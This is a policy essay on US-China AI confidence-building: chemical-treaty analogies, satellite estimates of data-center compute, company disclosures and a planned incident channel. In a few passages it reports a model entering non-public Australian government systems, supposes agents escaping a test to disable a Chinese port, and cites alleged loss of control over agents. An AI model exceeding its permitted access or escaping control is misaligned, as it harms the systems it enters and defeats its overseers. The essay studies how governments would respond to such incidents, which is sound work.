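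If an American developer publishes a false system card, a Chinese official can complain about the company, but Washington has promised nothing. If Washington had declared the same facts under a treaty, it would have to answer for the error, and it would have a reason to check the company's figures first because its own credibility would depend on them. This government responsibility is probably the most useful part of the Convention's model for reassurance between states, and it would work even if the developer had no wish to reassure anyone.

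Deciding what to declare would be harder for AI than for chemicals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons for AI from the chemical schedules, which sort substances by risk, but stresses that such analogies have significant limitations. Sarin has a fixed structure, so a chemist can identify it from a sample. An AI model's abilities depend on its tools, its instructions and any further training, and no international list defines which abilities are dangerous enough to declare.

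States could instead declare the computing power used in training, much as chemical plants declare tonnes, but they would have to revise the threshold often. A tonne of phosgene is as poisonous now as it was in 1997, while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, to take an illustrative rate, a model that required 10^26 operations would require about 10^25 a little over three years later, and could fall below a threshold meant to cover it. The change to the chemical schedules after the Salisbury attack took 27 months, long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models.

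AI transfers would also be harder to verify because models can be copied. When a company ships ten tonnes of a chemical, its stock falls by the amount the buyer receives, so inspectors can compare the two records, even if states keep them poorly. A developer that sends a copy of its model abroad still has the original, so no shortfall appears if it doesn't report the transfer. A thief could also run a stolen copy at an undeclared site.

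Several proposals concentrate on hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips, because compliance seems relatively easy to verify there. Inspectors can count chips, and a large data center is hard to hide. Declaring chips would bring AI closer to the chemical case, but it would reveal only how much computing power a country has and not what its models do with it. It would also miss dangerous models that run on modest equipment.

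The OPCW has to divide its visits among more than 5,000 sites, whereas an AI inspectorate could visit every declared frontier developer several times a year and would have little need to select them at random. The main worry would be undeclared projects, and the chemical system is also weakest at detecting undeclared activity.

Trade secrets might be harder to protect at an AI developer than in a chemical plant. *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that verification may require on-site inspections and access to code and data centers. A chemical company can cover a control panel while inspectors check a tank, but an AI developer may be unable to show how it trained a model without exposing valuable methods. Cryptographers have developed ways to prove a fact about a model without revealing its weights, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the existing versions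 still reveal the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive.

A central store of such information would also attract spies. Between two meetings of its council in late 2025 and early 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and an advanced malware campaign. An international body that held details of unreleased AI models would probably be a more tempting target.

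The largest difference between chemical and AI declarations is that no treaty bans a defined AI weapon. Every chemical declaration helps show whether a state is keeping its promise not to make chemical weapons. Inspectors can't read intentions, but the Convention requires a toxic chemical's type and quantity to fit its stated peaceful purpose, and a tonne of sarin has no plausible peaceful use. A powerful general-purpose model always has peaceful uses, whatever a military also plans to do with it, so Beijing could learn from an accurate declaration that an American company had trained one and still not know whether it was a threat.

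Besides requiring industry declarations, the convention restricts its members' own armed forces. Members had to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by July 2023. Without these military commitments, accurate reports from pesticide factories would have reassured few governments. The major AI powers have accepted no comparable limit on their armed forces.

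States could start with something less ambitious than a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to learn from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. AI regulators could likewise agree on common standards for the reports they already receive and review one another's compliance, though a state could leave such an arrangement without breaking any treaty.

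Governments could also rehearse inspections now, as they did in chemical plants before they agreed on the Convention. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues for preparing verification before security fears force governments to act. American and Chinese officials could begin by inspecting a data center that does no sensitive work. They would learn which records can prove a claim, and companies could show which ones they need to protect.

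## Commercial satellite imagery as privately supplied transparency

A government can learn about a rival's data centers without waiting for an inspection treaty, because private companies photograph them from orbit and sell the pictures. Unlike AI developers, who describe their own products in system cards, these companies report on what other people are building.

### From spy satellites to a public market

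For most of the Cold War, only a few governments could see a rival's military sites from space, and they kept the pictures secret. In 1986, the French satellite SPOT 1 began taking images for sale, with each pixel covering a ten-meter square of ground. That spring, news organizations used civilian satellite images to show the reactor site at Chernobyl while the Soviet government was saying little about the accident. A 1992 American law opened the way for licensed private satellites, and in 1999 the commercial satellite Ikonos began supplying images with one-meter pixels.

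| Source | Ground covered by one pixel | How often it can photograph a place |
|---|---|---|
| Planet (United States) | About 3 m in its daily images, 50 cm in its sharpest | Most of the Earth's land once a day |
| Vantor, formerly Maxar (United States) | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day in some areas |
| Airbus (Europe) | 30 cm | At least daily |
| Chang Guang's Jilin-1 satellites (China) | About 50 cm | Up to 40 times a day, according to Chinese state media |
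| Sentinel-2 (European Union, free of charge) | 10 m | About every five days |

These rates are upper limits, since clouds block some images and other customers want the same satellite. Sharp images are cheap by government standards. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that Airbus charges in the low hundreds of dollars for one. A small foreign ministry or a newspaper can therefore check some claims that it once had to accept from an intelligence agency.

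### The missile silos of 2021

In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California reported that Planet's satellite images showed China building 119 apparent missile silos in the desert near Yumen. The construction sites lay about three kilometers apart in a grid, and many had the same kind of dome-shaped cover that China used at a known missile training site. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists identified a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 more silos.

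China had previously operated about 20 silos for long-range missiles, and it had not announced either of the new silo fields. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the Yumen site was a wind farm. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. Washington probably learned little from the private images, but they let everyone else check an American claim about China without trusting American intelligence.

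The satellite images didn't show how many of the silos would hold missiles. Lewis thought China might move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at every silo. Data centers present a similar problem, because analysts can see the buildings but have to infer what is inside.

### From cooling towers to chips

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centers need cooling equipment outside the building, where it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates computing capacity from this equipment. Its analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power they can draw.

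In the United States, the analysts can compare their estimates with permits. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied the method in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In the north zone, one roof had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the next had no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye judged that these buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. Four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling remained, two in the south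 zone and two in the west.

The table follows the estimate from there, with some figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its building-by-building record of the site.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling could support | Capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment | 286 MW |
| Adjust for empty racks | 286 × 0.76, the reported share of racks in use in the area | About 217 MW |
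| Leave out the building not yet running | 217 − 46 | About 170 MW |
| Convert power to chips | 170 million watts ÷ about 1,500 watts per chip | About 113,000 chips |
| Convert to a common unit | 105,000 newer chips × 0.76, plus a little for 8,000 older ones | About 81,000 H100-equivalents |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used American AI chip. Epoch AI's totals imply the figure of 1,500 watts, which includes each chip's share of the servers and networking. The value 0.76 appears twice by coincidence, first as the share of racks in use and then as the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C relative to an H100.

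Cottier and Bye judged which buildings were running by looking for moving fans, which leave colored "ghosts" in some satellite images, and for water vapor above the cooling towers. They couldn't see the chips, so they inferred the type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They took the performance figure from Huawei's disclosures. An outside estimate can therefore depend partly on what the company says about itself.

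The 90% confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost a fourfold difference. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, though it tuned its cooling model on some of the same data it uses to check the model. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of power, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

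The type of chip can matter more than the power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a Chinese site with 169 MW, almost exactly the power of Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it appears to use Nvidia's weaker H20 chips. If the analysts had guessed the wrong chip at either site, their estimate of its computing capacity could have been off by a factor of two or more, even if they had counted the fans correctly.

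The estimate is still good enough for some purposes, such as comparing Horinger with the largest data centers. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI has since listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, and even the top of the range for Horinger would be less than a tenth of that.

### Gaps in the coverage of China

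Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are American. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the same data, shows only three Chinese sites among the 86 in the database in September. It attributes the low count to the limits of open sources rather than to where the computing power is.

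*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. The authors' company, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. Horinger, Zhangbei and Bayin Ulanqab together draw about 560 MW, roughly 2% of that. The comparison is unfair to Epoch AI because the 24 GW includes ordinary data centers, but it suggests how much a foreign analyst would still have to examine.

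Chinese sites are also harder to study. Epoch AI often learns about an American site's generators from its air quality permit, but many countries publish less. Chinese builders often put electrical substations inside buildings, where a satellite can't see them. New cooling designs may also make a site's power capacity harder to estimate. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 MW that has no central chillers. It may have other visible equipment, but analysts would need a new way to estimate megawatts from it.

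The Chinese government can therefore learn more from public sources about American data centers than the US government can about Chinese ones. The US government can partly compensate with its own spy satellites, but most other governments can't.

### What images cannot show

Satellite images can't show what a data center is computing. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a military simulation, and the cooling fans run in each case. Images also can't show whether a developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities or protected the weights from theft, so a government worried about loss of control would learn almost nothing from even a perfect count of chips.

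Even the user of a data center is often unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger, but lists both the chips' owner and their user as "ByteDance (speculative)." AI companies commonly rent computing power from others under secret agreements, and a military could do the same without changing how the building looks.

Satellite images are most useful while a data center is under construction, when cleared land, foundations and roofs show how fast it is growing. Much less is visible once it is running. The images therefore help most in estimating how much computing power a rival will have in a year or two. A system card can't be used for this because it describes a model that already exists.

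### Licenses, contracts and requests

Every American company that operates an imaging satellite needs a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the license lets the government order the company to withhold images for national security. Officials call this power "shutter control," and according to CJR, they have never formally used it.

The US government has also limited access to commercial satellite imagery by buying satellite time. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp images of the country. In 2020, the government narrowed its powers to restrict imagery, acknowledging that foreign satellites could produce much of the same data. Restrictions now have to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

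The government is also a very large customer, which gives satellite imagery companies good reason to agree to its informal requests. In 2022, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, gave Maxar a contract worth up to $3.2 billion over ten years. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50% in 2025, faster than the rest of the company.

Ukraine relied on a US government platform for Maxar's satellite images. In March 2025, when President Trump paused intelligence support, Washington suspended Ukraine's access for several days. Maxar did not break any promise to Ukraine, because the US government had bought the images and could decide who saw them. CJR reports that Vantor and similar companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

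The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 led to much longer restrictions. On March 6, Planet announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On April 4, it said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, Reuters reported (Shakil 2026). Vantor also limited access but told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

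The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the images to attack American and allied forces. That serious concern explains the 14-day delay better than the indefinite one, as the nonproliferation researcher Sam Lair pointed out. Lair guessed that the real reason was embarrassment. In the first days of the war, commercial images had helped show that the United States had probably bombed an elementary school, killing 175 people, a finding the Pentagon initially disputed. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company.

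According to Planet's email to its customers, the government had asked companies to withhold the images voluntarily. Nobody therefore had to decide whether an indefinite blackout across several countries met the "smallest area" and "shortest period" test. The government acted more formally with Anthropic in June, when it suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5 by letter.

Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, reports that in July Planet restored access to about 250,000 images taken since March 9, which document damage to almost 800 Iranian military sites. But in November, Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, relayed a New York Times report of new pressure on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. On December 2, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего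 Востока* (2026) reported that companies were restricting images of the Middle East.

### Chinese images of American forces

Chinese companies had no such restrictions. MizarVision, a start-up in Hangzhou, uses AI to label ships and aircraft in satellite images. FlightGlobal reports that MizarVision posted images of two American carriers on February 26, two days before the war began. They showed aircraft on the deck of the USS Gerald R. Ford, and the USS Abraham Lincoln apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman. A Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima describes later posts in which the company claimed to track American bombers flying from a British base. The Journal couldn't verify MizarVision's claims.

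MizarVision doesn't disclose where it gets its images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it combines Western and Chinese data. The House Select Committee on China accuses Airbus of being a likely source (*Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China*, 2026), though Airbus said the committee chairman's letter contained many inaccuracies.

On May 8, the United States imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that The Earth Eye supplied images to Iran and that Chang Guang photographed military facilities to meet Iranian requests, but it accuses MizarVision of publishing "open-source images detailing U.S. military activity." American analysts did much the same in 2021 when they published satellite images of China's missile silos, though not during a war.

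The American blackout also failed to hide the damage to American bases. Iran released its own satellite images of its strikes, and The Washington Post compared them with older Planet images and blurrier European ones. The newspaper identified 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the public had known about. Ten of the structures weren't in the Iranian images, but the reporters found them in Planet's archive.

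### Reporting on others and reporting on oneself

An imagery company has little to gain from faking a picture of somebody else's military base. A competitor can photograph the same place the next day, and customers who caught the company lying would stop paying. An AI developer that misreports a test of its unreleased model is less likely to be caught, because often nobody else can repeat the test.

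Two cases in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* show how outside images can correct a company's account of itself. On April 21, 2025, Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed that parts of the foundations were missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," according to the report. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, where the company had permission for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after people complained.

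Imagery companies can still mislead by choosing which true pictures to release. Early in the Iran war, Vantor gave the press some sharp images, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. None of the MizarVision posts that the Journal describes shows Chinese forces. Bill Greer, who cofounded a nonprofit satellite venture, warned that companies can use selective release to tell a false story "from a very trusted medium." A foreign ministry can reasonably trust a single image more than a company's selection of images.

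Competition between countries makes it harder for one government to suppress satellite imagery. When Washington asks its companies to stop releasing images, European, Chinese and even Iranian images remain, and their owners have different reasons for choosing what to show. But if Washington stopped OpenAI from publishing a system card for an unreleased model, no Chinese company could publish a substitute, because it couldn't test the model. Open weights come closest to giving AI the same protection, since anyone with a copy can run the tests.

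Third parties aren't automatically neutral either. Epoch AI sells research and advice, and in 2025 it admitted it had been too slow to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Its data center estimates are easier to trust than that history might suggest, because it publishes its methods and anyone can buy the same images and recount the cooling fans.

### When exposure alarms

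Members of Congress cited the newly discovered silos as a reason to build new American missiles, and the discovery reassured no one in Washington. An accurate picture of a threatening program makes the threat more believable, and the state that runs it may resent the exposure. The sanctions on MizarVision show that the United States can treat publication itself as a hostile act.

Satellite images can reassure a government when they show less than it feared. In 1961, American spy satellites revealed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than Washington had expected. But American officials then publicly announced their superiority, and some historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year.

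The Horinger estimate could similarly reassure American officials while pushing China to build faster. An American official who feared a huge secret buildup might relax a little on learning that Horinger, one of China's largest known AI data centers, has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese official could conclude from the same page, which also projects that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028, that China has to speed up construction.

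## What company disclosures can and cannot replace in state-to-state measures

Foreign governments learn new information from both satellite images and system cards. But states also use confidence-building measures to give each other notice, keep a communication channel open in a crisis, admit observers and limit their own actions. Companies can do part of this, and they do some of it better than governments.

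### Five functions of confidence-building

| Function | What company disclosure supplies | What only a government can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Test results, known failures and safeguards of commercial models | Facts about military and intelligence uses |
| Giving notice | Warnings before a product release | Notice of military deployments, and a duty to give it |
| Keeping a channel open in a crisis | Technical facts about what a model did | A statement of whether the state ordered it, and a decision to hold back |
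| Allowing observation | Open weights, and access for outside assessors | Visas, export licenses and access to government sites |
| Limiting activity | Restrictions on the company's own models and customers | Limits on the armed forces and on every company in the country |

Companies are most useful for exchanging information, because they know the most about commercial models and already publish much of it.

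Company disclosures are less useful for giving notice. OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra 27 days before releasing it, not far short of the 42 days' notice of large military exercises that European states promised one another in 1986. But because of that promise, if a state moved 13,000 troops without announcing it, its neighbors knew that something was wrong. No developer has promised to announce every powerful model, so a foreign government can't conclude anything from a developer's silence.

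In a crisis, a company can explain what its model did and how to stop it, but it can't credibly rule out that an intelligence agency was involved, because it may not know. It also can't promise that its government will hold back while the other side investigates.

Observation and limits also depend on the developer's home state. If Washington again required a license for foreigners' access, as it did with Claude Fable 5, a developer would need permission to admit Chinese assessors. A developer can refuse military work, but only the government can set a limit that applies to every supplier. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement soon afterward.

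### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China set the official baseline during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts that the White House and China's State Council published afterward. In both texts, the two countries establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agree to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026," and the State Council "in November 2026."

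*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks that prepared the visit. Besides an AI safety channel, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). If an AI model breaks into a military network, officials will have to decide whether the AI channel or the military memorandum applies.

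Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller American description of the dialogue in a speech on November 10. He said the United States and China must work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, The Straits Times reports. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The warning would therefore have to come from the model's country of origin rather than the country under attack. Bessent also expected to discuss human control and pre-release testing, but China's public summary listed neither subject. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

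It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. In September, IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that this meeting might be the promised exchange. As of November 17, the governments had announced no separate date, according to EconoTimes. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability," but does not mention a separate AI round or the incident channel.

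Bessent described a firmer result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No company could have offered that limit. The limit also goes beyond a 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

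Bessent's wording varied within the interview, from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation." The second, narrower wording might allow a drone to choose a single target by itself. Xinhua's account contains no agreement about military decisions, so the two published accounts don't establish what China has promised.

The agreement did not pause the rivalry. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

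### Thresholds, staff and replies

Neither government has said publicly which incidents the channel covers. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the American proposal in September concerned incidents that threaten national security. The agreed texts refer only to "incidents." *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it isn't clear what kind of notification each side would give.

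EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Officials could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The published passages on the channel do not require a reply, and calls to Beijing have failed before. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China's military also refused an American call during the 2023 balloon crisis.

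Staffing may be difficult. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the US and China, where the people who know how to test models are often not the officials with authority. CAISI, the US government's testing center, has the most experience with frontier models but has no power to regulate. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff. In China, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake, but none clearly has the job of evaluating frontier AI.

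The earlier AI dialogue met only once, in Geneva in 2024. Asia Society argues that it ended with the change of US administration mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. Jake Sullivan recalls that the incoming Trump team showed little interest. That seems at least as good an explanation, since better staffing would not have helped much if nobody in charge wanted to talk.

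### A port that stops working

An AI model has already broken into a foreign government's computers by accident. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during training and evaluation, one of its models entered parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service that were not open to the public. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The episode was probably easier to handle because Australia is an American ally.

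Suppose an American developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese port's computers. The cranes stop on Friday night. On Saturday morning the developer finds the intrusion in its logs and shuts the agents down, but they have left behind software that may still be running. Officials in Beijing know only that the attack came from American servers.

The developer could publish what it knows, possibly within a day, though its lawyers would probably want more time. The admission would be fairly believable because it is embarrassing. But the Chinese public would read it at the same time as the Chinese government, which might have to respond before it could check the facts. Beijing would also notice that Washington had said nothing, and could suspect that the report was a cover story for an intelligence operation. The port's owners and the developer's shareholders could use the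 admission in court.

The news could also reach Beijing through the company's home government. California's reporting law would be little help, because it probably wouldn't count a stopped port as a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. Even if it did, the company could take 15 days to report it, and the news might never reach Washington. A better law could require a report to a federal office within hours. Officials would then have to understand the report, consult the security agencies and get permission to call Beijing. If, for illustration, four offices each took six hours, Beijing would hear on Sunday morning.

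The delay would be useful because the US government could say that no American agency had ordered the attack. If Chinese officials later caught the US government lying, they would have little reason to believe anything else they heard through the channel. The US government might also decide not to call, because its intelligence agencies might want to keep quiet about the flaw the agents had used, or use it themselves.

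The developer could instead warn the Chinese government directly. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, exists partly to receive such warnings. Within an hour, an engineer could send it the addresses the agents had used and instructions for removing their software. That would do more to limit the damage than a blog post or a diplomatic call. But the company might need an export license to share some of the details, and American officials would want to know why it had gone to Beijing first. Chinese officials might not know whether the company was speaking only for itself.

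A Chinese developer whose agents stopped an American port would have even less freedom to share information with the U.S. government. Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid anyone to share information about undisclosed software flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. China has also proposed export controls on 23 more AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries involved say the changes would allow normal international exchanges, but a company lawyer would want written confirmation of that before anyone contacted the U.S. government.

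| | Public report only | Through the home government | Direct to the foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day, or longer if lawyers object | Hours to weeks, depending on domestic law | About an hour |
| What it can credibly convey | That the company's model did the damage | That no government agency ordered it | How to stop the damage |
| Main legal risk for the company | Lawsuits that use the admission | Penalties for a late or false report | Export rules, and an investigation at home |
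| Likeliest misreading | A cover story for a state operation | A delay that looks like concealment | A private message that Beijing takes for an official one |

A sensible response would use all three routes. The engineer's warning should go first, with a copy to the home government. The government should call within hours to say whether it was involved, and the company should publish its account once the port is safe. The developer needs standing permission to send the warning so that it doesn't have to apply for an export license while the cranes are stopped.

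### Filling a gap, supporting talks or delaying them

The case for relying on company disclosures is strongest when governments aren't talking. After the Geneva dialogue lapsed, the United States and China had no regular official channel on AI until 2026, and Chinese officials learned about Claude Mythos Preview from Anthropic's announcement. But they also wanted to know whether the US government would use the model against China. Anthropic could not answer that, and its announcement gave them no one in the US government to ask.

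That is a reason to treat company disclosure as a supplement to official channels. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two states can set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they recognize that both are vulnerable. Sun wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents. Only governments can set these up, but in an accident like the one at the port, most of the facts would come from a company. Lim and Kok see the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap in the American proposal.

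*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Company documents can't create that habit, because officials can read them for years without having to answer one another.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that company openness encourages official measures, though a more skeptical view is that it may delay them by making them look unnecessary. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos helped bring the two governments into talks. Washington also announced the incident channel a few days before Trump signed the White House Accord with AI companies, so it evidently didn't think the companies' promises made a channel unnecessary.

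The worry is more convincing when applied to domestic rules. As long as the White House relies on voluntary commitments, no general federal law requires developers to report accidents to the government, so American officials may have nothing to send through the channel. Governments can also become less open while companies publish more. Asia Society relays a report that in June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while they implemented a new executive order. A pause leaves foreign readers more dependent on company reports, though nobody has shown that those reports contributed to the decision.

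On balance, the record best supports the view that company disclosures supplement state-to-state measures rather than replace them. Disclosures have given governments reasons to talk and information to discuss, but the only reported limit on military AI came from a meeting between presidents.

### Linking company reports to official channels

A government could check a company's report and vouch for the result, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it backed OpenAI's risk rating for Astra. The United States already has some of what it would need to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let CAISI evaluate their models under voluntary agreements. The June executive order also encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

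The developer, CAISI and the Commerce Department would all have to agree to any endorsement of test results. Any statement about military use would also need the agreement of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, which have little reason to tell Beijing what it most wants to know. The new benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so foreign readers would at best see a conclusion without the test behind it.

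CAISI's political position is also weak. In April, according to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. It isn't obvious which Chinese ministry could sign an endorsement.

Governments might find it easier to endorse a narrow claim. Since April 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Neither the US nor China wants other countries or terrorists to get such help, and Asia Society suggests this may be the easiest area in which to begin technical exchanges. The two governments could each confirm that they had tested their country's leading models for this danger, without having to publish the questions or the answers.

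In the port case, a shared incident form would be more useful. The company would state when the intrusion began, which systems it affected, whether any agents were still active and how to remove them. Its government would add whether any state agency was involved, whom to call and when to expect the next update.

States agreed on something similar in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which they adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. China and the United States both joined later. The convention covers accidents at private facilities as well as state ones. Members must promptly notify countries that may be affected, supply specified facts, keep a contact point available around the clock and, as far as practicable, answer follow-up questions quickly. But reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. An AI agreement could likewise leave out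 military systems at first, which would make it easier to sign but much less reassuring.

The two governments would have to agree on a threshold for alerts. OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents in at least 80 cases during testing, and if every case like those triggered an alert, officials in Beijing might stop reading the alerts. A rule based on effects, such as damage to a working system in the other country, would probably exclude most of those cases and include the port. Both governments could also promise to acknowledge every alert within an hour, even if they had nothing else to say yet.

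In the United States, the Treasury and the security agencies would have to accept the form, and Congress would probably have to require companies to fill it in. In China, the foreign ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security would all want a say.

Assessors acceptable to both states would be the hardest to arrange. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member reject individual inspectors in advance, and the United States and China could use a similar rule to agree on a list of assessors. The developer would have to give them access, and its home state would have to allow foreigners in. Some Chinese experts already oppose deep inspection, and American officials would worry about losing trade secrets.

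Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For example, American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on one downloadable model from each country, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and compare their scores. Because the weights are already public, no developer would have to grant special access, and only the testing bodies and the officials above them would need to agree. The exercise would show whether the two sides can agree on which results are dangerous, though it would reveal nothing about closed models such as Mythos, which worry Beijing more.
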